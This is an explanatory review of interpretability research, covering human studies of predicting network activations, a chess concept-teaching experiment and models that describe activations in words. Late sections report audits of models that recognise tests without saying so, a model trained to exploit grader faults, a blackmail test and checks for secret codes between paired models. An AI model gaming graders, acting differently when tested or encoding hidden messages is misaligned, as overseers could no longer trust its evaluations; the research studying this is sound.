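| Model | Training material | Clicking score | Fine similarity | Coarse similarity |
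|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Images with category labels | 86 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Images with category labels | 80.3 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 80 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 85.1 | 40.8 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 86.8 | 41.9 |

The last four are foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. All four scored lower than ViT-B, the supervised model of about the same size, and people's descriptions of features showed the same pattern. But two of them did about as well as the smaller supervised model. The supervised models may also have had an advantage because the test used photographs from ImageNet, a collection with category labels, and features that mattered for predicting those labels. Models trained on labels are likely to have features that correspond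 to such categories.

Researchers measure similarity by showing people three images and asking which is the odd one out. They then check how often the same image is the odd one out in a model's representation. Random guessing would match people's answers a third of the time. Fine similarity concerns details within a category, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, while coarse similarity concerns broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass.

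All six models matched people well on fine similarity, and the small differences between them didn't predict the clicking scores. They matched people much less well on coarse similarity, and the models that did better tended to have features that were easier to find (a correlation of 0.84). This makes sense if people recognise a feature by the category it belongs to. A model might match people on how similar two butterflies are but group animals with unrelated objects, and a feature based on that grouping would be hard to recognise. The correlation also fits the experiment by Peterson and colleagues, in which people found a network's categories easier to learn after the researchers had adjusted its similarities to match human ratings.

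The evidence for this explanation is weak. Colin and colleagues calculated more than two dozen correlations across only six models. On another set of similarity judgements, the correlation between coarse similarity and clicking score was 0.71, which is not significant with so few models. CLIP had the best coarse similarity but only a middling clicking score.

The clicking scores correlated even more strongly (0.91) with how concentrated a model's features were in one part of the image. When a feature covers half the picture, people have little to point at. But Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found no reliable effect of this kind among individual units in the two-choice test. The studies used different tasks and kinds of unit, so both results could be right.

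People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. Those who described DINOv2's features were the most confident, at 3.68 on a five-point scale, although DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score and their descriptions agreed least with one another.

### Clearer computed images

Computed images have improved since Borowski and colleagues tested them. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) introduced a method that computes an image to match real photographs, rather than to maximise a unit's activation. The photographs may be pictures of a certain class or those that activate the unit strongly, and the computed image should produce a similar spread of activations in the network's earlier layers. This discourages the repetitive patterns that make many older images hard to recognise.

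In one study, 58 people rated how well computed images matched a given word and how well they matched photographs that activate a unit, and also described images in their own words. VITAL's images did best in all three tasks. When participants described an image without knowing its category, the typical similarity between their description and the category's name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for other methods, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

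This shows that people can more easily recognise what the images depict, but participants didn't have to predict any activations. The improvement also comes partly from the photographs. If a unit responds to a texture that is common in pictures of dogs, images based on those pictures might look more like dogs, and a viewer might confidently give the unit the wrong name. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit. Using their images in the test with covered photographs would show whether this works.

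### Turning the dials

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) let people control a representation directly. A generative model turns the representation, a short list of numbers, into an image or another kind of data. The user sees a target and the model's current output, and changes the numbers until the output is close enough to the target. The display updates immediately and shows the remaining distance.

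One of their models draws curves using

x(t) = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

The five numbers z₁ to z₅ control the slope of a line, its height, and the size, frequency and starting point of a wave along it. If the target slopes more steeply than the current curve, the user only has to increase z₁. In another model that draws the same curves, one number might change both the slope and the size of the wave, so correcting the slope would make the wave the wrong size. Researchers call the first arrangement disentangled and the second entangled.

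Ross and colleagues found that people's performance on their task distinguished entangled from disentangled models much more reliably than performance on a conventional test, in which people guessed the value of one hidden number from examples. The task also distinguished between methods for modeling handwritten digits, for which nobody knows the correct list of properties.

This resembles the experiments in which blind people controlled the camera connected to a vibrating chair. Ross and colleagues expected the task to teach people what the numbers mean, provided the numbers have an intuitive meaning. A language model's activation vector would be much harder to learn this way because it has thousands of numbers instead of five, and changing one of them may have no visible effect on the text.

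### Did people improve with practice?

None of these studies trained people over days or weeks, and most of their designs made it hard for participants to become familiar with a particular unit. The results mainly reflect the visual skills participants already had.

Borowski and colleagues gave feedback after every trial, and most participants said they changed their strategy as they went along. However, the practice trials used different units from the main trials to avoid learning effects. At the end of the first experiment, participants repeated a few trials. Accuracy rose slightly with photographs and fell slightly with computed images. It rose most in the trials without examples, where participants had nothing to interpret and could improve only by remembering the answer or guessing better. Many said they remembered the repeated trials.

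The lack of a difference between experts and other people also doesn't settle whether practice helps. The experts knew about neural networks, but they had not practiced predicting activations for hundreds of hours, as Victor Zue had practiced reading spectrograms.

In the test with covered photographs, participants got feedback only during practice. Two of the researchers who designed the test also took it and scored 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the public. Familiarity with the task evidently didn't help much, though the researchers also had little chance to learn about individual units.

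In the study of nine networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel barred people from taking part more than once because learning could have biased the results. Some people took part again anyway, and the researchers excluded 10,570 responses for that reason alone. They published the excluded responses along with the rest, so someone may be able to check whether the repeat participants improved.

The later studies by Colin and colleagues also gave people only a few practice trials, in sessions of 10 to 13 minutes. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, they acknowledge that understanding a complex visual pattern usually takes learning with feedback. They conclude that a single-trial score is better evidence of how unambiguous the images are than of whether anyone understands the feature. VITAL's participants mostly gave ratings, which had no right answer to learn from.

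A proper training experiment would be easy to design. Participants could practice on the same 20 units for several weeks, with immediate feedback and photographs from the whole range of activations. They would then be tested on those units with new photographs, as would a control group that had practiced for the same amount of time on different units. If the first group did better, it would have learned something about those particular units as well as about the task.

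### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments use the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, although other inputs activate it moderately. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a more thorough test. After seeing examples, participants mark each of 16 parts of an image as having low, medium or high activation, and half the images are chosen at random rather than for strong activation. Participants took 25 minutes on average, although the study included only two features, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water.

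The tests also favour features that people can see. Changes to an image that are too small to notice can change a classifier's answer, so some units may respond to patterns that are invisible to people. Participants would fail on such a unit even if it behaved consistently, and they would score the same on a unit that responds to unrelated things. A display of activations might reveal a unit that responds to an invisible pattern, because its activation would be high whether or not anyone could see why.

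Language models are the most important omission. A two-choice test with text is possible, but participants would have to read 18 example passages and two test passages. At 50 words each, that makes 1,000 words, or about four minutes of reading per trial, compared with four to nine seconds in the test with covered photographs. Participants also couldn't get a general impression of nine passages at a glance, as they can with nine photographs.

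Colin and colleagues mention one comparison for language models, by Bricken and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic. It covered 162 features and used text from the whole range of activations, which avoids the problem of testing only extreme cases. Features from a learned dictionary were much easier to interpret than neurons. But one of the paper's authors did all the scoring, so the result doesn't show how well other readers would understand the same features.

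## Studies of people who learned a model's behaviour or concepts

People can learn a model's behaviour or concepts without looking at its activations. Most people who use a model care more about what the whole model will do than about how strongly one unit will respond to a photograph, and they can learn a good deal about the model's behaviour by watching its answers. Researchers have also extracted concepts from a network's activations and taught them to people through ordinary examples.

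### Learning a model's quirks

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) trained people to predict a model that answers questions about photographs. The model chose every answer from a list of 1,000 and was right about 62 per cent of the time on a standard test, compared with 83 per cent for people. Its mistakes followed patterns, such as naming a dominant colour in the photograph when asked the colour of grass that wasn't there. It had no mechanism for counting, so it often answered "2" to questions beginning "How many".

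Each participant saw 100 photographs one at a time, all with the same question, such as "What time is it?" Some participants predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others tried to pick its exact answer from the list of 1,000. One group was told how the model had done after each of the first 50 photographs, and another group got no feedback. The last 50 served as the test, with no feedback for anyone. Fourteen people took each version.

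| Task | Simple rule | No feedback | Feedback on 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the answer be right? | 58% (always say yes) | 63% | 76% |
| What will the answer be? | 31% (give the model's usual answer to that question) | 21% | 51% |

Part of the gain in the second row came from learning which answers to expect. For example, the model answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time, which a newcomer would be unlikely to guess. The simple rule is therefore a fairer comparison than the group without feedback. Trained participants beat the rule by 20 percentage points, so they must also have learned how the answers depended on the picture.

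In another version, participants trained on groups of 4 to 16 photographs that had all produced the same answer. This made the pattern easier to see, and they guessed right 69 per cent of the time during training, compared with 49 per cent for people who trained on single photographs. But they scored 42 per cent on the test, which used single photographs. A course in reading activations could fail similarly if it taught people with groups of similar examples and then expected them to judge one vector at a time.

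Three more groups got feedback plus information from inside the model. One group saw a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers. Another saw a map of the words and image regions it gave most weight to. The third saw a heatmap from a method called Grad-CAM, which estimates which parts of an image led to the answer. None of these groups did significantly better than people who got only feedback, though with 14 people in each version, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the displays.

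The bar chart may have contained little useful information. A program that used only the model's confidence in its top answer correctly predicted the model's success 60 per cent of the time, while one that used the probabilities of all 1,000 answers did so 81 per cent of the time. The useful information was spread over many numbers, which a program can use much more easily than a person can. The program also had about 81,000 training examples, while people had seen 50, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

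### When explanations help

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations of a network's answers help people predict further answers. One of their networks classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students predicted each network's answers before and after seeing explanations. Half of the network's answers in the test were wrong, so the students couldn't do well just by working out the right answers.

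Two of the five kinds of explanation produced a clear gain. LIME, which approximates a network's behaviour around one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income predictions by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71 per cent. Prototype explanations, which show the most similar example the model has stored, added about 10 points when students had to predict the effect of changing the input. No method clearly helped with the film reviews, and neither did combining several explanations.

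One item shows how an explanation can work. The network had classed "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and students had to predict its answer after a program changed some of the words. LIME gave most of the positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which the program had left unchanged. Students gave three right answers out of six before the explanations and five out of six afterwards.

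The results need some caution because the main analysis contains 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected to pass the usual test of significance even if no explanation worked. The students' ratings of how well an explanation showed the network's reasons did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, pointed out that people in this design always saw the inputs without explanations first, so they might have improved through practice. In their experiments, they split 1,150 people into separate groups. Participants studied 15 images with a classifier's answers, five at a time, and after each five predicted its answers to seven new images. Some groups studied the images with heatmaps, but nobody saw heatmaps during the tests. One control group got heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image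 and were unrelated to the classifier.

The table shows average accuracy over the three tests for the controls and two of the six heatmap methods. Half of the husky, wolf and fox images were ones the classifier got wrong.

| What the classifier distinguished | No heatmap | Unrelated heatmap | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% | 74% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75% | 77% | 83% | 85% |
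| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 56% | 54% | 56% |

The first classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. A viewer who sees a heatmap covering the snow can work this out and apply the rule to any new picture. Three of the six methods, including SmoothGrad but not Grad-CAM, helped significantly with the leaves, but none did with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier used but not what about that part mattered. If it marks the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the ears' shape, size or colour matters. In line with this, heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two categories looked more alike. Pictures of raw activations have the same limitation.

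### Guessing the labels of odd images

Some images look meaningless to people but get a confident label from a classifier. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, asked people to guess these labels. When choosing between the classifier's label and another one, people with no training usually picked the classifier's.

In their reply, *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers argued that the agreement was weak, varied greatly from image to image and depended on which alternatives people could choose from. For example, someone who sees yellow and black stripes and has to choose between "school bus" and "strawberry" can get the answer from the colours alone, without knowing anything about how the classifier works. Guessing the label from a list of 1,000, as in the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues,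 would be much harder.

### Spotting machine-written text

People can also learn a model's habits without trying to. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to read the same 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, and judge whether a human or a language model wrote each one. Four of the readers never used language models for writing. They flagged 57 per cent of the machine-written articles but also about half of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The other five, who often used language models for writing or editing, flagged 93 per cent of the machine-written articles and only 3 per cent of the human ones.

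These five then judged 240 more articles, including some by other models and some that the researchers had tried to disguise. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. The researchers never told them which answers were right, but the five had presumably had plenty of feedback before the experiment, because someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows that the chatbot wrote it. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition were therefore easier to meet than they would be for someone reading activations.

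It is less certain that exposure alone made the difference. The researchers started with one frequent user who did almost perfectly, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four also did well, so the first user was probably not a lucky find. But people who write and edit for work may also be unusually attentive readers.

The readers could explain much of their skill. They mentioned vocabulary in 53 per cent of their explanations, and many also noticed repetitive sentence patterns or quotations in which everyone sounded the same. Russell and colleagues compiled the readers' clues into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o. With the guidebook and instructions to reason step by step, GPT-4o caught 78 per cent of the machine-written articles across all five sets, compared with 71 per cent with neither, but it also mistook more human articles for machine-written ones. It caught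 3 per cent of the articles that another model had written to avoid the guidebook's clues, while the five readers' majority vote caught them all.

This resembles Lamel's attempt to turn spectrogram reading into rules, which captured only part of what the readers did. GPT-4o may also have applied the guidebook badly. Pangram, a commercial detector trained to classify text, did about as well as the readers' majority vote, another case of a trained program performing comparably to people.

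Such a skill can go out of date quickly. One reader caught 93 per cent of the articles that GPT-4o had written and paraphrased, but only 17 per cent of those from a newer model, o1-pro, and none of the o1-pro articles written to pass as human. The reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them often. All the models in the experiment date from 2024, and readers would have to learn new signs for later ones.

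None of this shows what happens inside a model. In the experiment, 63 per cent of GPT-4o's articles contained the name Emily or Sarah, as did 70 per cent of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two companies trained these models separately, and their activations would look quite different, yet a reader who knew about the names could use the same clue for both. Because the clue doesn't depend on the models' internals, it reveals very little about them.

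### Finding a new concept in AlphaZero

Other researchers started from the model's activations. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that probes could still predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the full account of the grandmaster experiment that first appeared as a preprint in 2023.

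AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and replies. At any position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept might explain why it preferred one line, and that the concept corresponded to a direction in activation space. To find this direction, a program looks for the vector v that minimises

‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every move t.

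Here zₜ⁺ is the activation vector at one layer after move t of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is the corresponding vector for the rejected line. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, and keeping it small tends to make most entries zero.

Suppose a layer has three activations. The chosen line produces (2, 1, 0) and then (3, 1, 1), while the rejected line produces (1, 1, 0) and then (1, 2, 1). With v = (1, 0, 0), the chosen line scores 2 and 3 and the rejected line scores 1 both times, so the first activation alone separates the lines. A working program must also require a minimum gap between the scores, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition.

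This procedure finds plans that increase something, and reversing the inequality finds plans that prevent something. Because a real layer can have 16,384 activations, a great many vectors will separate two short lines of play. Schut and colleagues therefore added conditions from rejected lines that branched off a move or two later, but many of the remaining candidates still meant nothing or applied to only one position.

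The researchers started from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that any concept they found would probably be one AlphaZero had learned late in training. They then focused on two late layers where activations from AlphaZero's own games varied along more independent directions than activations from human games (8,269 compared with 7,857 in one of the layers). The board positions themselves did not show this difference.

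### Keeping the concepts that can be taught

To find out whether a candidate was useful, Schut and colleagues first tried to teach it to another network:

1. They found more positions in which the chosen line scored higher on v than the rejected line at every move. These served as examples of the concept.
2. As the student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of these positions.
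3. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the examples.
4. They tested it on the remaining examples.

For comparison, the researchers trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved more slowly on the concept's positions, so the benefit did not come only from copying a stronger player. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

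The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from k directions, using each set separately. A concept passed only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of 1,000 original candidates would have survived both filters.

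The novelty test compares games, which are only a rough guide to what people know. A concept could pass the test because grandmasters seldom reach the positions where it applies, even if they would understand it immediately.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, which differed between players. For each concept, the players first tried to find the best move in four puzzles, then studied those puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last stage. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

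| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster suggested moving a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead, which justified the detour's apparent loss of time. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

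Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small. The usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain would then be at most about 2.7 times its standard error, but it still probably wasn't just luck.

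The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The grandmasters may have learned to expect AlphaZero's less natural moves in general, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. The experiment with student networks dealt with the same problem by training some of them on random positions. A similar control for people would have been a group of strong players who studied AlphaZero's lines in positions unrelated to the concepts. No one appears to have repeated the grandmaster experiment with more players or a control group.

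The grandmasters also never found out which puzzles shared a concept. This spared the researchers from having to explain ideas they struggled to describe, but it makes it more plausible that the grandmasters learned about AlphaZero's style in general.

### Using a concept and recognising it

The grandmasters were tested on predicting what the model would do. They saw only chessboards, and the lesson did not teach them to find a concept in the network itself, where it appears as v·z, a weighted sum of thousands of activations.

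A more realistic skill would be judging which of two lines of play scores higher on v. Experimenters could also mix puzzles from several concepts and ask the grandmasters to sort them. The published results include neither test. A grandmaster who could make these judgements could tell interpretability researchers when a vector groups positions that have nothing in common, and perhaps suggest what it stands for. Schut and colleagues tried to interpret each new concept by linking it to known ones, such as controlling space or recapturing a piece, but they warn that any short label would oversimplify.

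This kind of help may matter most in a network's later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another grandmaster-level chess network. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may encode those concepts in a form the method couldn't detect, or they may represent the game in ways that have no human name. Someone who had learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples might be better at suggesting what such a layer encodes, but would still need a program to detect when each concept was active.

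## What human intuition adds when models describe activations in words

Verbalisers are the main alternative to a trained human reader, because people can use them without any practice in reading activations. Barratt built an early one in 2017 for a small network, and researchers now build them for large language models.

### Asking a model about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activation vectors. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study (the target) with some extra training. To find out whether the target represents a film review as positive, a researcher runs the target on the review and copies the vectors for a few tokens from one layer. The researcher then gives the oracle a prompt that contains a question and one placeholder for each vector. At each placeholder, the program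 adds the copied vector v to the oracle's own vector h, after scaling v to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

The oracle then answers in words. It learns from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about labelled texts, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the point in a text where a vector was taken. For the model Qwen3-8B, training took the equivalent of ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

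Some of the tests required information that was not in the text. In one, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models had learned the tastes of 100 invented people, and the oracle received only activations from a sentence giving a person's name. Oracles for three open models correctly answered about 14 per cent of questions such as what the person's favourite food was, compared with 5 per cent for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent correctly. These scores are low, but they show that the oracles extracted information a reader couldn't have got from the text.

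Karvonen and colleagues also found that oracles often guess wrong and usually answer even when they have little information. Lamel's spectrogram readers had a better sense of their own limits. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as anyone with the text could.

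### Turning an activation into text and back

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and for much of what an activation contains, nobody knows the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models at Anthropic to work as a pair. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a few short passages of English in place of the list of dictionary entries:

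1. Another model summarises many pieces of text, guessing what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The pair first learns from these summaries, because without this start the descriptions came out as nonsense.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target, receives an activation vector h where a word would normally go and writes a description.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's earlier layers, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
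4. A program calculates the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The verbaliser gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors, and the reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce them.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the pair's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the pair gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The pairs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. After the first step alone, when the descriptions mostly summarise the preceding text, the score is typically already 0.3 to 0.4.

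The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a secret code. Translating descriptions into French or shuffling their points lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little. For one model, accuracy on classification questions rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

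They also tested whether editing a description would change the target model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model switched to the new rhyme only about half the time, but this is the kind of evidence that the *explaining why* rung of the ladder of tests requires.

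### Audits with and without people

Anthropic uses these descriptions to look for problems in models before release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered, and often before the prompt gave any plausible reason to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

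Another audit looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of the activation at any of them referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4 per cent. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the descriptions reflect something real.

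In a third case, an AI agent read the descriptions to investigate a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit known faults in the programs that score its answers. With natural language autoencoders, the agent could find this root cause of the model's odd habits without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. But it did not find significantly more of the habits themselves.

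Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations could reveal more than the text itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. Descriptions can therefore bring out information that a weak model fails to report, but a stronger reader may not need them.

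### Models trained to explain themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took their training answers from existing interpretability methods. Their models learned to describe what activates a feature, to predict what happens when a researcher replaces an activation with one from another input, and to predict whether removing part of the input will change an answer.

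The target model in the table is Llama 3.1 8B. In the first column, another model rates how well each description of a dictionary feature matches the reference description. The second column measures how well a description of a whole activation vector predicts where that vector's direction is active in other texts. Both scores are out of 100.

| Source of the description | Dictionary features | Whole activations |
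|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with help converting the vectors | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

A much larger model was worse at describing the target's activations than the target itself, and giving it a better way to convert the vectors closed part of the gap. Li and colleagues call the target's advantage privileged access to its own internals. But the predecessor did as well as the target, so the advantage may come mainly from using a similar internal code, and a person shares far less of that code than any of these models does.

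### Why train a person at all?

These results strengthen the argument for training a probe instead of a person. A verbaliser can also be used to answer questions for which nobody thought to label data, and that flexibility was the best remaining reason to prefer a human reader. Training is quick, too. The joint training for Google's Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, and it doesn't always have to be repeated when the target model changes. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder could be reused on lightly modified versions of its target, although the largest model they tested showed a noticeable loss of quality.

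The descriptions also suit human readers better than a display would, because people have practised reading English all their lives. But each description is about 500 tokens long, or perhaps 375 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read one for every token in a 10,000-token conversation, so either another model has to read them or somebody has to choose which ones to read.

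### Good matches and bad descriptions

Descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were true more often than specific claims, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

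Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training checks whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, when it should check whether the description correctly explains what the activation does. A description can identify an activation without explaining it, much as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

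In an independent experiment with similar training on Qwen3-8B, the descriptions captured the general situation but lost much of the content. The reconstructed vectors were accurate enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 about 96 per cent of the time. But when the text was about Alice giving away apples, the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. For simple sums, the descriptions mostly gave numbers like 5, 10 or 12 whatever the answer was. Yet for sums of medium difficulty, a linear probe could recover the answer's first digit from the same activations every time.

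Bazzani and Mossing found further evidence that a more accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better description. As training continued, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. A short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions much more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

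The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it can work things out for itself. If it recognises a sum from the activation, it might solve the sum and report an answer the target had not yet reached. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier research in which verbalisers often reported their own knowledge instead of the target's, and the conversation alone was enough to solve existing benchmarks.

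Even the evidence that models recognise tests may show only that they represent some prompts as artificial-sounding. Šekrst and Geld point out that such a representation would respond to the same changes as a belief about being tested. The experiments show that the descriptions track something in the activations, but the word "belief" comes from the verbaliser.

### A test against the transcript alone

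*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to the ladder's test for *predicting what the model will do*. The researchers collected surprising behaviour from ordinary use and changed the prompts to see what affected it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

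An AI agent then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. The control version saw only the transcript. Other versions could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, but none did better than the control. This held for two target models and with agents from three companies. The tools sometimes helped, but they misled the agent about as often. Descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

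Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do with a different prompt. If so, even a person with a lot of practice could not learn much about this from activations, and neither could a verbaliser.

### Where a trained eye might help

Verbalisers make many mistakes, and a person who can also read the activations could help catch them. Suppose 20 of 100 descriptions are wrong, and a person looking at a display of the activations doubts 12 of the wrong descriptions and 8 of the right ones. Of the 80 descriptions that remain, 8 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent. This works only if the person's mistakes differ from the verbaliser's, so the person cannot have learned to read the display from the verbaliser's own descriptions.

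The benefit to human readers is hypothetical, and programs can already check the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions with sparse autoencoder features and generally found strong agreement. When Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's wrong answer to a sum, the descriptions suggested it was relying on an answer it had worked out earlier, and an attribution graph supported this. The reconstructor was less useful as a check. Removing a true claim from a description usually increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

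A trained person might also notice things that the descriptions leave out. A score of 0.7 means that 30 per cent of the variation is missing from the reconstructed vectors, and some of it may be hard to express in words. A display could show the difference h − ĥ for each token, and a person who had seen thousands of such displays might recognise an unusual one. A program could flag large differences, so to add something the person would have to recognise differences that were odd in kind, even if they were small. No experiment has tested whether people can do this.

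A more practical use of human intuition is choosing which activations to describe. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, descriptions of activations at 50 sampled tokens revealed less awareness of being tested than the model's own text did, because the sample often missed the short passage where the model mentioned being tested. A person could scan a display of the whole conversation that takes little compute to produce, then request descriptions only where something seemed to change. This would require less detailed perception than naming an input, and the descriptions would give fairly quick, though not always correct, feedback.

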